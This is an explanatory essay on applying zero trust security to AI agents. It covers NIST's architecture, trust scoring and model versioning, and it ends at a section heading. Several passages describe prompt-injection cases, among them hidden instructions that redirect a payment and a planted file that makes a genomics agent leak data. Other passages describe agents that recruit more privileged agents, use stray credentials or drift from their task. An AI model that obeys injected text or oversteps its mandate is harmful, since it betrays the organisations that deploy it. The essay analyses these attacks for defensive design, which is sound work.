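# Why zero trust security is hard to apply to AI systems that change and cannot be fully inspected

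## What zero trust checks, and what an AI model is

Zero trust is an approach to computer security that grants no user, device or program trust by default and decides each access request on current evidence. Most of that evidence concerns who is asking, which machine they are using, and whether that machine is in good order. Organisations adopted zero trust to control people on laptops and conventional software. AI models now work on the same networks, and a model can present a valid credential from a well-maintained machine and still behave differently next week. The claim that AI defeats zero trust starts from this possibility.

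### From the perimeter to zero trust

For decades organisations defended their networks at the edge. A firewall separated inside from outside, and anyone who got inside could reach a great deal. An attacker who takes over one machine can move from it to others, which security engineers call lateral movement, and a defence at the edge does nothing to stop this. Remote work and cloud services then left many organisations with no single edge to defend. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, credit the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security chiefs, with publicising the problem in 2004 under the name de-perimeterization.

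John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, coined the term "zero trust". Forrester's *A Look Back At Zero Trust* dates his idea to 2009. He set it out in *No More Chewy Centers* (2010), using the title to mock an old trade saying that a network should be like an M&M, hard outside and soft inside. His main example was an insider, Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a firm that supplied software to the big American credit bureaus. The job gave Cummings access to the clients' passwords, and he sold credit reports to a criminal ring at $60 each. The thefts involved about 30,000 identities and continued for two years after he left the job, until a customer of one bureau noticed odd bills.

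Kindervag drew three rules from cases like this: secure every resource wherever the request comes from, give each user the least access the work requires, and inspect and log all traffic. The third rule matters most for AI because it still applies after users are let in. At that point, Kindervag wrote, "we verify that they are doing the right thing". Zero trust therefore included a check on conduct from the start, but this was the hardest part to carry out. According to ISC2's *15 Years of Zero Trust* (2025), organisations of that period commonly logged only a fraction of what their systems generated because they lacked bandwidth and disk space.

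The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, set out an architecture for zero trust in August 2020, when it published the text by Rose and colleagues as Special Publication 800-207. The publication's vocabulary is now the common one. Under its definition, which NIST's *Glossary* repeats, an organisation never grants trust implicitly and must keep evaluating it. The approach is also long past the design stage. For *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2025), a practice guide, NIST worked with 24 technology companies and other collaborators to build 19 example systems from commercial products.

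### The seven tenets

Rose and colleagues reduce zero trust to seven tenets, which they call an ideal that a given organisation may not reach in full. In plain words:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource that needs protection. An employee's own phone may count too, if it can reach company systems.
2. Location earns nothing. A request from a desk inside headquarters must meet the same requirements as one from a hotel room.
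3. Access lasts for one session. The organisation evaluates the requester before it opens the session and gives only the privileges that the task needs, and clearance for one resource does not carry over to the next. The rule is looser than it sounds, since the evaluation may have happened "sometime recently" and not directly before the transaction.
4. Policy is dynamic. The same person with the same password may get a different answer on a different day, because the decision also takes in the software on the device, the time, the network location, reports of attacks in progress, and any measured departure from the person's usual pattern of use.
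5. The organisation monitors the condition of every device and application it owns or works with. It patches what it can. A machine with a known vulnerability, or one that an attacker has subverted, may get worse treatment than a healthy one, up to a refusal of all connections.
6. Evaluation continues after the door has opened. Policy can require a fresh login or a fresh authorisation after a set time, when the user asks for a new resource or modifies one, or when activity looks anomalous. How often to do this is a compromise between security, usability and cost.
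7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its devices, network and traffic, and uses it to improve its policies.

Behaviour counts as evidence under both the tenet on dynamic policy and the tenet on continued evaluation. The behaviour in question is mainly access behaviour, meaning which resources a subject requests, when, and how much of them. (NIST uses "subject" for any person, application or other non-human entity that makes a request.) Access records show only indirectly whether the subject then does its work well or honestly.

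### One request, from laptop to database

The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point carries out that decision by opening, monitoring and closing the connection. NIST divides the decision point into a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which sends the resulting commands.

Suppose an employee with a company laptop wants to open the human resources database. In one arrangement that Rose and colleagues describe, a small program on the laptop intercepts the request and forwards it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. An identity system gives the engine the employee's account, role and login results. A diagnostics system reports whether the laptop's operating system is patched and whether the laptop has unapproved software. The engine also receives threat feeds on current attacks,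 logs of recent activity, and the data access policy, which lists which data the employee's role permits them to access. The engine then applies its trust algorithm, the rule that uses this evidence to decide whether to grant access.

If the answer is yes, the administrator sets up a channel between the program on the laptop and a gateway directly in front of the database, passing along details such as a network address and a session key. The laptop program and the gateway, which together form the enforcement point, then connect and exchange encrypted data. The channel closes when the work is done, the session times out, the employee fails a renewed login, or a security alert leads the administrator to cut it.

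Each enforcement point has an implicit trust zone behind it, where everyone is trusted at least to the level set by the last gate. Rose and colleagues compare this zone to an airport boarding area, where passengers who have passed the security checkpoint mix with staff and aircrew, and all are considered trusted. The checkpoint cannot apply further rules to anyone past it. Zero trust therefore moves the gates closer to the resources and makes each zone as small as possible.

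Zero trust does not remove all risk. Rose and colleagues concede that an attacker who has both the credentials and the laptop of a human resources employee may still get into the employee database, because the employee's account is meant to have that access. The architecture limits such an attacker to the resources that the stolen account could already reach.

### The trust algorithm

Trust algorithms differ in how they combine evidence. A criteria-based algorithm works as a checklist: the organisation writes down the conditions for each resource, and a single failure means refusal. A score-based algorithm adds up weighted evidence and compares the total with a threshold:

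S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and the engine allows the request if S > θ

Each x represents one piece of evidence and equals 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. Each w is the weight the organisation gives that evidence, and θ is the threshold for the resource. If a request falls below the threshold, the engine can still grant more limited access than the subject asked for, such as permission to read a file but not change it.

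*Zero Trust Score-based Network-level Access Control in Enterprise Networks* (Bradatsch, Miroshkin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Alice wants to reach her company's code repository. She enters the right password, which is worth 5 points. The threshold depends on risk, and here it is 10 because the repository's server runs outdated software, so the engine refuses her. Suppose, for illustration, that the engine also gave 4 points for a laptop the company knows and 3 for connecting at her usual hour. Her score would then be 5 + 4 + 3 = 12, and she would get in. If she connected at midnight instead, she would lose the 3 points for her usual hour and be refused with a score of 9.

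When a trust score is a sum, evidence of one kind can make up for a lack of another. With a threshold of 6, someone using Alice's known laptop at her usual hour would get in without the password. One way to prevent this is to score the user, the device and the communication channel separately and require each to pass, as in a version that Bradatsch and colleagues also propose. *Authentication and identity management based on zero trust security model* (2024) describes another, a design for small clouds that grants access only if a conventional rule-based check returns "permit" and the score also reaches its threshold.

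NIST leaves the choice of weights in the formula to the organisation or to a vendor's proprietary method, and expects a period of tuning in which the system turns away people it should admit. *Trust Quantification on Zero Trust Architecture* (Nam, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which compares 50 studies of trust scoring, calls NIST's treatment of the algorithm "largely conceptual". A trust score is best read as a policy choice expressed as a number. It does not estimate the probability that the subject will behave properly, and two careful organisations could give the same request quite different scores.

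Bradatsch and colleagues gathered 29 trust attributes from a literature review. These inputs to zero trust checks include passwords, patch levels, device location, typing habits and request rates, and all describe a user, a device or a communication channel.

Algorithms also differ in whether they consider a subject's recent history. A contextual algorithm does, while a singular one evaluates each request on its own. Rose and colleagues describe a human resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day and one day asks for more than 100. Each request is within the employee's role, so a singular algorithm can approve them all, but a contextual algorithm can raise an alert. Rose and colleagues recommend contextual algorithms where the infrastructure allows them. This approach assumes that a subject's past is a fair guide to its normal behavior, which is usually true of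 an office worker with a settled job.

### Models, weights and sampling

Most of the AI systems that organisations now connect to their databases and email are built around large language models. A large language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and computes how likely each possible fragment of text is to come next. The numbers that determine the function's behaviour are called weights, and are unrelated to the weights in a trust score. GPT-3, a model from 2020, had 175 billion of them, a figure cited in *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of zero trust for groups of cooperating models.

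Developers set a model's weights by training rather than by hand. A program repeatedly feeds the model text, measures how far off its predictions are, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Later rounds of training reward answers that human or automated graders prefer. The result is a file of numbers. Unlike an ordinary program, it has no line such as "refuse requests for salary data" that a reviewer could find.

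To write an answer, the model usually draws each fragment at random according to the probabilities it has computed, adds the fragment to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If the model gives fragment i a raw score zᵢ, its probability at temperature T is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

With two candidates scoring 2 and 1, the first comes up about 73 percent of the time at temperature T = 1 and about 88 percent of the time at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, its probability approaches 100 percent. So at ordinary settings, the same model can answer the same question in two ways within a minute, even though nothing is faulty and its weights have not changed. Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) built an access control system out of language models in *Agentic-ZTA*, and set the temperature to zero for this reason.

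Many organisations that use a model never hold its weights. They send text to a provider's servers through an application programming interface (API), a defined way for one program to call another, and receive text in return. The provider keeps the weights and the software, hardware and settings used to run them, so the customer sees only the model name, the request and the reply. Other developers publish their weights, so organisations can download them and run the model on their own machines.

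### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools. The model itself produces only text. A surrounding program detects tool calls, which are pieces of text in an agreed format that name a tool and the details to pass to it, such as "look up employee 4471" or "send this email". The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text in front of the model, and lets the model continue. An agent handling an expense claim might read the claim, query the human resources database, check a spending limit and order a payment, with no person involved along the way. The tool call matters for zero trust because it turns the model's text into a request that an enforcement point can stop.

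The same loop creates a weakness that conventional software has in a much milder form. An agent receives its orders and the material it reads as one stream of text, and nothing in the model guarantees that it will obey only the orders. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in that material, which is called prompt injection. If the expense claim contains an instruction in white type to pay a different account, the agent may do so, and the payment request will carry the agent's genuine credentials. When several models work together, the problem can spread because, as Liu and colleagues point out, one model's corrupted output becomes the next model's input.

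Rose and colleagues described a similar risk for NIST in 2020, before agents of this sort were in use. They warned that an attacker might trick software that helps administer a network into performing a task that the attacker has no privilege to perform. They added that such software might face weaker login checks than a person, such as a simple API key where a human would need a second proof of identity.

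### Three places for an AI in the architecture

An AI system can be the resource that zero trust protects. A company that runs its own model will want to stop outsiders from copying the weights and to control which employees can query it. This is mostly familiar security work, because the weights are a file and the model runs as a service. But Liu and colleagues would also extend least privilege to the model's ability, routing each request to the least capable model that can handle it.

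An AI can also sit inside the policy decision point. Roy and colleagues built a system of nine agents, one of which runs the process. Three check identity, digital certificates and signs of threat, and any of these can refuse a request on its own. If all three let it proceed, the other five assess factors such as compliance and past activity. The system then combines the assessments into a confidence-weighted score and compares it with a threshold. It reached 95.0 percent accuracy on a set of test scenarios. This shows the design can work, but one wrong decision in twenty is a lot for a busy organisation that handles thousands of access requests a day.

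The hardest questions arise when the AI is the subject, the party asking for access. An agent fits NIST's definition of a subject, and the decision point can check its key, the machine it runs on and the resources it has requested before. But Liu and colleagues note that a language model often serves as both the user's interface and an actor in its own right. When a payment request reaches the gateway, the person who set the task, the agent that chose the step and the author of a document the agent read may all have influenced it, but the credential identifies at most one of them.

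## The argument that AI systems defeat zero trust, premise by premise

Valid credentials on an agent's payment request do not settle whether the agent's owner wanted the payment. The argument that AI systems defeat zero trust builds on this gap, in four premises and a conclusion:

1. An access decision rests on checks of the subject's identity and state.
2. Such a check can guide the decision only if the thing it examined is still the thing that acts, and only if the properties it examined predict conduct.
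3. AI systems change after the check.
4. The properties that a check can examine in an AI system do not reveal how the system will behave.
5. So checks of identity and state are not enough, and an organisation must check an AI system's behaviour as it happens.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) come close to making the whole argument in *AI Identity*, a survey of about 80 sources. They write that every current mechanism authenticates only an agent's "container", such as a token or a certificate, and not its "content", meaning the weights, the instructions it runs under and the intent behind its next tool call. An agent with perfect credentials can depart from its mandate a moment after login because of an injected instruction, a tool call it made up, or a change between model versions.

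Either change or opacity alone is enough to make a model fail the test in premise 2. A model whose weights never change fails if nobody can predict its conduct from what was checked, and a perfectly readable model fails if the provider replaces it overnight. Both problems are matters of degree. Providers do update models without changing their names, and researchers can read some of what a model computes, but far from all of it.

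If identity and state checks are not enough, an organisation could monitor the agent's behaviour, but it could also give the agent so little access that its behaviour hardly matters. For example, an agent that can only read the canteen menu needs no monitoring. To reach its conclusion, the argument therefore needs a further premise, that useful agents have enough access to do serious harm without exceeding it. This seems true of agents that pay invoices or edit production code.

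Another option is to have a person approve each action, but this quickly becomes less effective. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn in *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST post on agent identity, that agents which keep asking for permission train their users to click "allow" by reflex. Attackers already exploit the same habit by sending login prompts until the victim accepts one.

### Identity, integrity, authority and conduct

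The word "trusted" runs together four properties that can come apart.

*Identity* is who or what is making the request, and a key or a badge is evidence of it. *Integrity* means nobody has altered the thing since someone approved it, which a matching file hash can support. *Authority* means someone entitled to do so has permitted this action on this resource. *Good conduct* means the subject uses its authority as the people who granted it intended. A certificate can support any of the first three, but evidence of conduct must come from what the subject does.

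Even an AI agent's identity has several layers. Otsuka and colleagues separate the model (the weights), the agent (a model with particular instructions and tools), the workload (one running process) and the authority that a person has delegated. A check on one layer can succeed after another has changed. For instance, a check on the model can still pass after an attacker has corrupted the agent's instructions.

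Authority is hard to separate from conduct. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may issue refunds up to a set limit. A refund within the limit passes the access check, but according to the paper, a standard authorisation engine cannot determine whether that refund needs a manager's approval or the customer's consent, or whether the company has suspended refunds at the time.

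That overstates the difficulty. An organisation can write a suspension period or a required manager's signature into its access policy, and policies that take account of circumstances are an old idea. Whatever the organisation foresees and writes down this way becomes a matter of authority. The rest is a matter of conduct, such as whether the customer's story was believable. For agents, the rest is large because, as *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out, policy languages assume that the person writing the policy knows the possible actions in advance, but an agent chooses its own.

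### A hijacked agent and a borrowed badge

Supercomputing centres, where many research groups share machines and storage, provide a clear test of these distinctions. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with permission to process genomics data for one project. An attacker plants instructions in a file that the agent will read. The agent follows them and sends sensitive data out inside its encrypted traffic to the company that hosts its language model. The centre has to allow that traffic because the agent cannot work without it.

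Li and colleagues call this a hijacked authorised agent. It passes the identity check honestly, since it is the agent it appears to be. Its weights and software are the approved ones, and its user really does have permission to read the files. Only its conduct has failed. (Their remedy, a system called AEGIS, compares an agent's actions with declared limits.)

This case does not depend much on premise 3, because the model is the same before and after the attack and only its input text has changed. If "the system" means weights and software, the argument rests on opacity, since nothing in the approved files showed that this text would compromise the agent. If "the system" also includes everything the agent has read during the task, it changes with every document, and any check of it is out of date after the next tool call.

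Some of the harm in this example also comes from giving the agent more authority than it needs. Shared file systems at these centres usually grant access by user, so an agent working on one project can read all of its user's other projects. A stricter zero trust design would limit the agent to the one project it needs, but that project's data could still leave through the channel that the agent must have.

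The pattern is older than AI, and security engineers call it the confused deputy. The classic case, which *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells, involves a FORTRAN compiler with the right to write usage statistics in a protected directory. A user asked the compiler to put its debugging output in a file and gave the name of the billing file in that directory. The compiler had permission to write there, so it overwrote the bills. In the paper's definition, a user U and a deputy D form such a case when four things hold:

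- U lacks a certain privilege.
- D has it.
- U sends D a request.
- D exercises the privilege as a consequence.

The definition applies unchanged when U is the author of the poisoned file and D is the agent. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) has the shortest account of the agent version: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

An engineer could fix the compiler by making it check the caller's rights to the named file. An agent is harder to fix because the attacker's request is somewhere in a page of ordinary text, not in a separate field that a program could check. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind an instruction, so an agent with few permissions can often get an agent with more access to act for it.

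Suppose a contractor has a badge that opens a server room, and overnight the agency sends someone else with the same badge. The door opens, as it did for the hijacked agent, but this time because the identity check gave a wrong result. The permission belongs to the original contractor, so the check has failed even if the newcomer behaves well. A better identity check, such as a guard who compares the person's face with a photograph, would fix this.

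The AI counterpart of the new contractor is a provider that puts a different model behind an old name. The customer's key, the address and the contract stay the same. Better evidence about which model is running would help here, but it wouldn't help with the hijacked agent, which is still the model everyone believes it to be. Anyone who claims that AI "breaks" identity checks should say which of these two problems they mean, because fixing one may not fix the other.

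### Between the check and the use

Premise 3 describes a new instance of a familiar flaw, called time-of-check to time-of-use, in which a program checks a condition and then acts as if it still holds after it has changed. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) takes its definition of the flaw from a 1996 paper on file access by Matt Bishop and Michael Dilger. In the standard example, a program confirms that a user may write to a file, an attacker swaps the file for another, and the program writes to the wrong one.

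With agents, the gap occurs between one tool call and the next. Lilienthal and Hong began with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, an existing test environment that covers banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. They removed the prompt injection tasks and those with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They searched these by hand for tasks in which an early call reads something and a later call assumes that it has not changed. They found 56 such tasks, which is a count of opportunities for attack rather than successful attacks.

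Their three defences helped somewhat, together reducing the share of executed runs that contained the flaw from 12 to 8 percent. In the Slack environment, joining each pair of vulnerable calls into a single operation cut the average wait between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. An automatic monitor caught at most a quarter of the vulnerable sequences. The tests used GPT-4o, which is now old, but a better model does not remove the gap, because it comes from the way agents work in steps. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports later work that found the same race in ten open-source browser agents, where a page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

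Permission can also become outdated. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this authorisation decay. A tool call that was proper as the first step of a task may be improper as the fiftieth, if the user has since changed the instructions or the job is already done. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) includes a live example with two working sessions. The component that carries out approved tool calls rechecked who was asking, the file path, the type of operation and the version of the permission. All of these matched, but it then overwrote newer work from the other session because it never checked whether the file had changed since the approval. The system let only this one execution through, so the test shows that the fault can happen but not how often.

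Narrower permissions reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examines agents that remember a user's approval and reuse it. Some attacks succeeded even when the system required an exact match on the action and the resource. Suppose a user approves running a script, and someone later edits it. The stored approval still matches the script's name, but running the script now does something different.

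The established fix for a gap between check and use is to combine them into a single step that nothing can interrupt. This works where a computer has something definite to compare, such as a file's revision number or a list of withdrawn permissions. It could also work for a model's version, if the provider disclosed it. But a model's disposition to act has no revision number, so an organisation could close the gap completely and still be checking a property that does not predict the model's behaviour.

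### "Zero trust already looks at behaviour"

Defenders of zero trust can fairly object that premise 1 misrepresents it as a single check of fixed facts on entry. NIST's tenets call for dynamic policy, behavioural evidence and renewed evaluation during a session. Rose and colleagues also warn against the mistake at issue, assuming that every later request is equally valid because the subject once logged in. They suggest that an organisation can model acceptable use from a subject's behaviour and refuse requests that do not fit the model.

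The idea also predates zero trust. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) places it in a longer line of work that includes usage control, a family of access models that check authorisation before and during use.

This objection refutes the claim that zero trust is static by design, but not the weaker claim that the usual behavioural evidence suits people and not agents. Rose and colleagues give the example of an accountant who normally works in office hours and one night tries to open the financial system from an unfamiliar place. An agent may work at all hours from the same data centre, so time and location are weak evidence of misuse. Requiring a fresh login, the usual response to suspicion, is also of little use. It can expose a thief who has Alice's laptop but not her second proof of identity, whereas a hijacked agent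 still holds its own key and passes again.

Agents need a check on whether each action fits the task. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) separates who an agent is from whether it should carry out a given operation now. A contextual trust algorithm could decide the second question if it had the right evidence. Li and colleagues write that conventional monitoring of user behaviour misses hijacked agents because their pattern of work looks normal. But their defence watches for files outside the project, unlisted network addresses and unusual volumes of data, and NIST's architecture has room for all three, so the shortfall is in what organisations measure and feed into it.

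### "Employees are opaque and changeable too"

Employers cannot read employees' minds, and an employee can become angry, indebted or blackmailed soon after passing a background check. Philip Cummings, the help-desk worker who sold credit reports, had legitimate access through his job. If opacity and change were enough to defeat zero trust, it would already have failed with people. Organisations manage these risks by limiting what each person can reach and monitoring for suspicious activity, and on this view they can do the same with AI agents.

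This is the best objection. It rules out any claim that AI is different in kind, so the reply has to rest on differences of degree.

Speed is the easiest premise to quantify. Suppose a permission lasts T seconds and its holder makes v requests per second. If an administrator withdraws the permission just after it is issued, but it isn't checked again before it expires, up to v × T requests get through. With a five-minute permission, that is 30 requests for a clerk who makes one every ten seconds and 6,000 for an AI agent that makes 20 a second.

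*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) uses this relation, from an analysis by Parakhin, to argue against checking authority only at the start of a task. If a permission instead expires after a fixed number of uses, speed no longer enters the calculation, and Parakhin found 120 times fewer unauthorised operations. Speed is therefore a serious problem, but it has a known fix. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly concludes that, in long tasks that pass through several agents, withdrawing a permission has to interrupt agents already at work rather than take effect the next time they start.

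Scale makes oversight harder. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found that they outnumbered human identities by 144 to 1. Most were probably ordinary software accounts, not AI agents, so the ratio mainly reflects the accounts that agents are being added to. Having so many identities also creates a risk that no single access check can catch. Chris Webber of Teleport, which sells access control products, notes in Help Net Security's *Zero trust AI agents demand a different kind of security* that actions can be destructive together even when each is authorised.

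The comparison with employees is weakest when AI agents are copies of one another, because copies tend to fail together. Suppose 100 clerks read the same fraudulent letter, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of falling for it. On average, one clerk will be fooled, and the chance that all 100 will be is practically zero. If 100 identical copies of an agent read the letters instead, and 1 percent of fraudulent letters fool the model, the average is still one failure per letter. But on average, 99 out of every 100 letters fool none of the copies, and one fools them all. Real copies fall somewhere in between, since random sampling and differences in context make them diverge, but an organisation that planned its defences for one bad clerk at a time would still be unprepared for many copies failing at once.

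A contextual trust algorithm compares current requests with past ones, which works for an employee with years of steady habits. Otsuka and colleagues argue that an agent lacks such a stable behavioural baseline. The same input can produce different outputs, its working context often resets, and a small configuration change can alter its behaviour.

This point is slightly overstated. An agent that does one narrow job can generate more records in a week than a clerk does in a year, and its owner can test it thousands of times before giving it any access, which no employee would accept. But those records lose their value when the model or its instructions change, and the trust algorithm may never detect the change.

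Fear of punishment also deters employees from some abuses that access control does not prevent. A clerk knows that stealing can lead to dismissal or prison. An AI agent has no legal standing, as Otsuka and colleagues observe, so any penalty falls on the people or company behind it.

### "Zero trust only ever promised to limit access"

A third objection is that the argument judges zero trust by a standard outside its scope. Rose and colleagues state the goal of zero trust as preventing "unauthorized access to data and services" and making the enforcement of access as fine-grained as possible. An authorised agent that uses its access foolishly has not defeated it, because no unauthorised access has occurred.

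This is correct as a point about wording, and "defeat" is the wrong verb. A hijacked agent inside a good zero trust architecture still cannot open resources outside its role, and this may be the most valuable protection the organisation has. Premise 2 also sets a higher standard for access checks than their designers did. The designers wanted a check to keep out subjects without permission, and it can do that without predicting anything about the subjects that have permission.

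The practical problem remains, because organisations never relied on access limits alone to control what people did. Managers reviewed work, colleagues noticed oddities, and contracts and courts dealt with the worst cases. An organisation that gives an agent a clerk's permissions does so without most of that supervision, so it can still be exposed even if zero trust is not at fault.

### Who holds which view

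The idea of applying zero trust to AI itself predates the current wave of agents. Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Never trust, always verify*, credit LaPlante and colleagues with the term "zero-trust AI", meaning that people may rely on an AI system but must keep verifying that it is trustworthy, which takes continuing effort. Tidjon and Khomh's own version places a policy decision point and an enforcement point between the person and the AI system, and adds verification at every phase of an AI project.

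The trouble is that the decision point would have to assess 12 properties, including fairness, well-being and sustainability, which Tidjon and Khomh drew largely from published statements of AI principles. A gateway can check a signature in milliseconds, but it is hard to see how it would test a single request for well-being. Tidjon and Khomh propose the design but do not build it. Its lasting contribution is the idea that the AI, like any other subject, should have to earn reliance continually.

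By late 2024 vendors had adopted half of the argument. Microsoft's *Agile Business, agile security* argued that static controls are poorly suited to generative AI because its outputs vary from run to run, and concluded that organisations therefore need zero trust even more. Microsoft sells zero trust products, so it had a commercial interest in that conclusion.

NIST has treated the matter as unsettled. In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked the public how zero trust principles could apply to agents, and how to establish least privilege for an agent "when its required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed". If nobody knows in advance what a task will require, the organisation must either grant the agent too much access or interrupt its work. The planned project covers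 agents inside organisations and, for now, excludes those from untrusted outside parties.

The August post, which draws on the public comments, is firmer. Fisher and Galluzzo accept that agents work far faster and at a far larger scale than people, and can take unpredictable routes to a goal, including using stray credentials they come across. They still hold that existing identity standards are the foundation to build on, and that many early deployments repeat old mistakes such as shared passwords and keys that never expire.

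In a piece published by the Japanese technology site @IT from material written in September 2026, the research and advisory firm Gartner similarly argues that AI agents do not change the core principles of zero trust. It says that trust cannot be static and that security teams should adjust an agent's permissions, tools and autonomy as its behaviour changes, even from day to day. *Preparing Zero Trust for AI Disruption*, from ISACA, a professional body for auditors and security staff, also argues that AI does not make zero trust obsolete and that verification should cover models, agents and automated actions.

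People who sell security products tend to stress what has changed. Webber argues that the main zero trust principles all need extending. Explicit verification must continue after login, least privilege must cover groups of agents, and the assumption that an attacker is already inside must also allow for an agent that drifts from its objective without any attacker. In TechRadar's *Why 'never trust, always verify'*, the chief information officer of Cato Networks, which sells network security, writes that a login shows only that the system recognises the agent, not whether its next action is safe. Both have a commercial reason to find fault with existing defences, but their recommendations are close to Gartner's: a separate identity for each agent, narrow permissions and constant monitoring.

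The main disagreement is between NIST and Otsuka and colleagues, who conclude that identity systems for agents cannot be extended from those built for people and must be designed from first principles. Their evidence partly favours NIST. They report that the payments company Block already runs agents in production on existing identity standards. They also cite a finding that only 21.9 percent of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6 percent run them on shared keys. An organisation that cannot tell one agent from another has not yet applied zero trust to them, so its problems are poor evidence that zero trust fails. Replacing shared keys would remove much of the risk, but a hijacked agent could still misuse the access it properly holds.

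## How a model changes while its name stays the same

Premise 3, that AI systems change after the check, covers more than new weights. Even if a provider keeps a promise never to alter a model's weights, the customer may see the model behave differently under the same name a week later, because other things also shape its replies.

### Nine layers under one name

An agent that handles expense claims runs on *weights* from a provider, which the company may have adapted by *fine-tuning*, a short further round of training on its own examples. Whoever runs the product places a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions, ahead of the user's text in each conversation. *Safety filters*, often smaller models, screen requests and replies. The *serving stack* is the software, hardware and settings that turn weights into answers. The surrounding program may add *retrieved documents*, such as the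 travel policy, and *stored memory*, meaning notes from earlier sessions. *Connected tools* determine what the agent can do, and its *inputs* are the claims employees submit.

| Layer | Who can change it | Does the customer hear of it? | Which identity check would notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider | Usually, if the version name is fixed; often not, if the name moves | A hash of the weights file, for someone who holds the file |
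| Fine-tuning | Whoever runs the training, often the customer | Yes, if the customer did it; people who use the finished product seldom do | A hash of the tuned model; a hash of the base model may still match |
| System prompt | The company that runs the product | Its own staff do, its users rarely | A hash of the prompt, for whoever wrote it |
| Safety filters | The provider | Rarely | None that the customer can run |
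| Serving stack | The provider or a cloud host | Rarely, unless something breaks | Neither the key nor the model name |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can edit the source, sometimes a stranger | Rarely | A file hash, for documents the company controls |
| Stored memory | The user, the agent, and anyone whose text the agent saves | Rarely | None in ordinary use |
| Connected tools | The owner of each tool | Sometimes, in release notes | A version check on the tool |
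| Inputs | Anyone who can send text | No | None; a login identifies the sender and not the content |

An agent's key and certificate stay valid when anything in these rows changes. The model name can be used to detect a change only in the weights, and only if the provider gives each new set of weights a new name.

A security rule can stop working when an agent's tools change, even if nobody edits the rule. In September 2026 Google replaced its Antigravity agent, which writes and runs code, with a new version. The old agent created files with a tool called write_file, and the new one uses write_to_file. The new agent also edits selected lines instead of rewriting the whole file. Google gave it a new name and published the differences. But if a company running the tools on its own machines had a rule against using write_file in certain folders, that rule would not match anything the new agent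 does.

### Fixed names and moving names

Some model names always refer to the same weights, while others are aliases that the provider updates to point to the newest snapshot. The two kinds can look almost identical. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot whose weights and configuration the company does not update, while claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. Anthropic's *Models overview* said that aliases for models of that older type typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release, and advised customers to use a dated name in production.

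Google also offers names that openly move from one model to another. In January 2026 it pointed gemini-flash-latest at a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, and in May at Gemini 3.5 Flash. Customers who choose a name ending in "latest" can at least expect the model to change. That was harder to tell from gemini-2.0-flash, which looks like a fixed version, but Google Cloud listed it among its auto-updated aliases.

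A provider can also switch customers to a different model after they have chosen a numbered version. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026. On 8 October, it deprecated that model and began routing requests for gemini-3.7-flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced this in its public changelog, but a program whose owner did not read it would have kept receiving answers, now from a different model.

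Redirecting requests keeps customers' products running. If the old name returned an error instead, the expense agent would stop, but its owner would know at once that any approval based on the old model had lapsed. Returning an error is probably better for a system that makes access decisions or moves money.

Settings can disappear as well. In July 2026 Google deprecated the temperature setting, which Roy and colleagues had fixed at zero.

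All of this assumes that the provider really runs the model it names, which outside audits can test only in part.

### When the world changes and the model does not

A system's failure rate can rise even if all its software stays the same. Let p(x) be the share of inputs of kind x, and f(x) the share of those inputs that the model gets wrong. The overall failure rate is then

F = Σ p(x) · f(x)

*Data drift* is a change in p, the mix of inputs. For example, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much a year earlier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model fails on 1 percent of ordinary questions and 20 percent of questions about personal troubles. If questions about personal troubles grow from 5 to 40 percent of the total, the failure rate rises from about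 2 percent to 8.6 percent, even though the model answers each question exactly as before.

*Concept drift* is a change in the right answer to the same input. Suppose the company lowers its hotel limit from $250 to $180 a night. An agent that still approves a $220 room is now wrong, so f has risen even though the agent's replies have not changed. An agent that looks up the limit for every claim would avoid this problem, as long as someone updates the document.

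A changed model also alters f, but it does so by changing its replies. Going back to the earlier version can repair a bad update, but it won't correct a change in f caused by a new mix of users or a new hotel limit.

### Habits and abilities: ChatGPT in 2023

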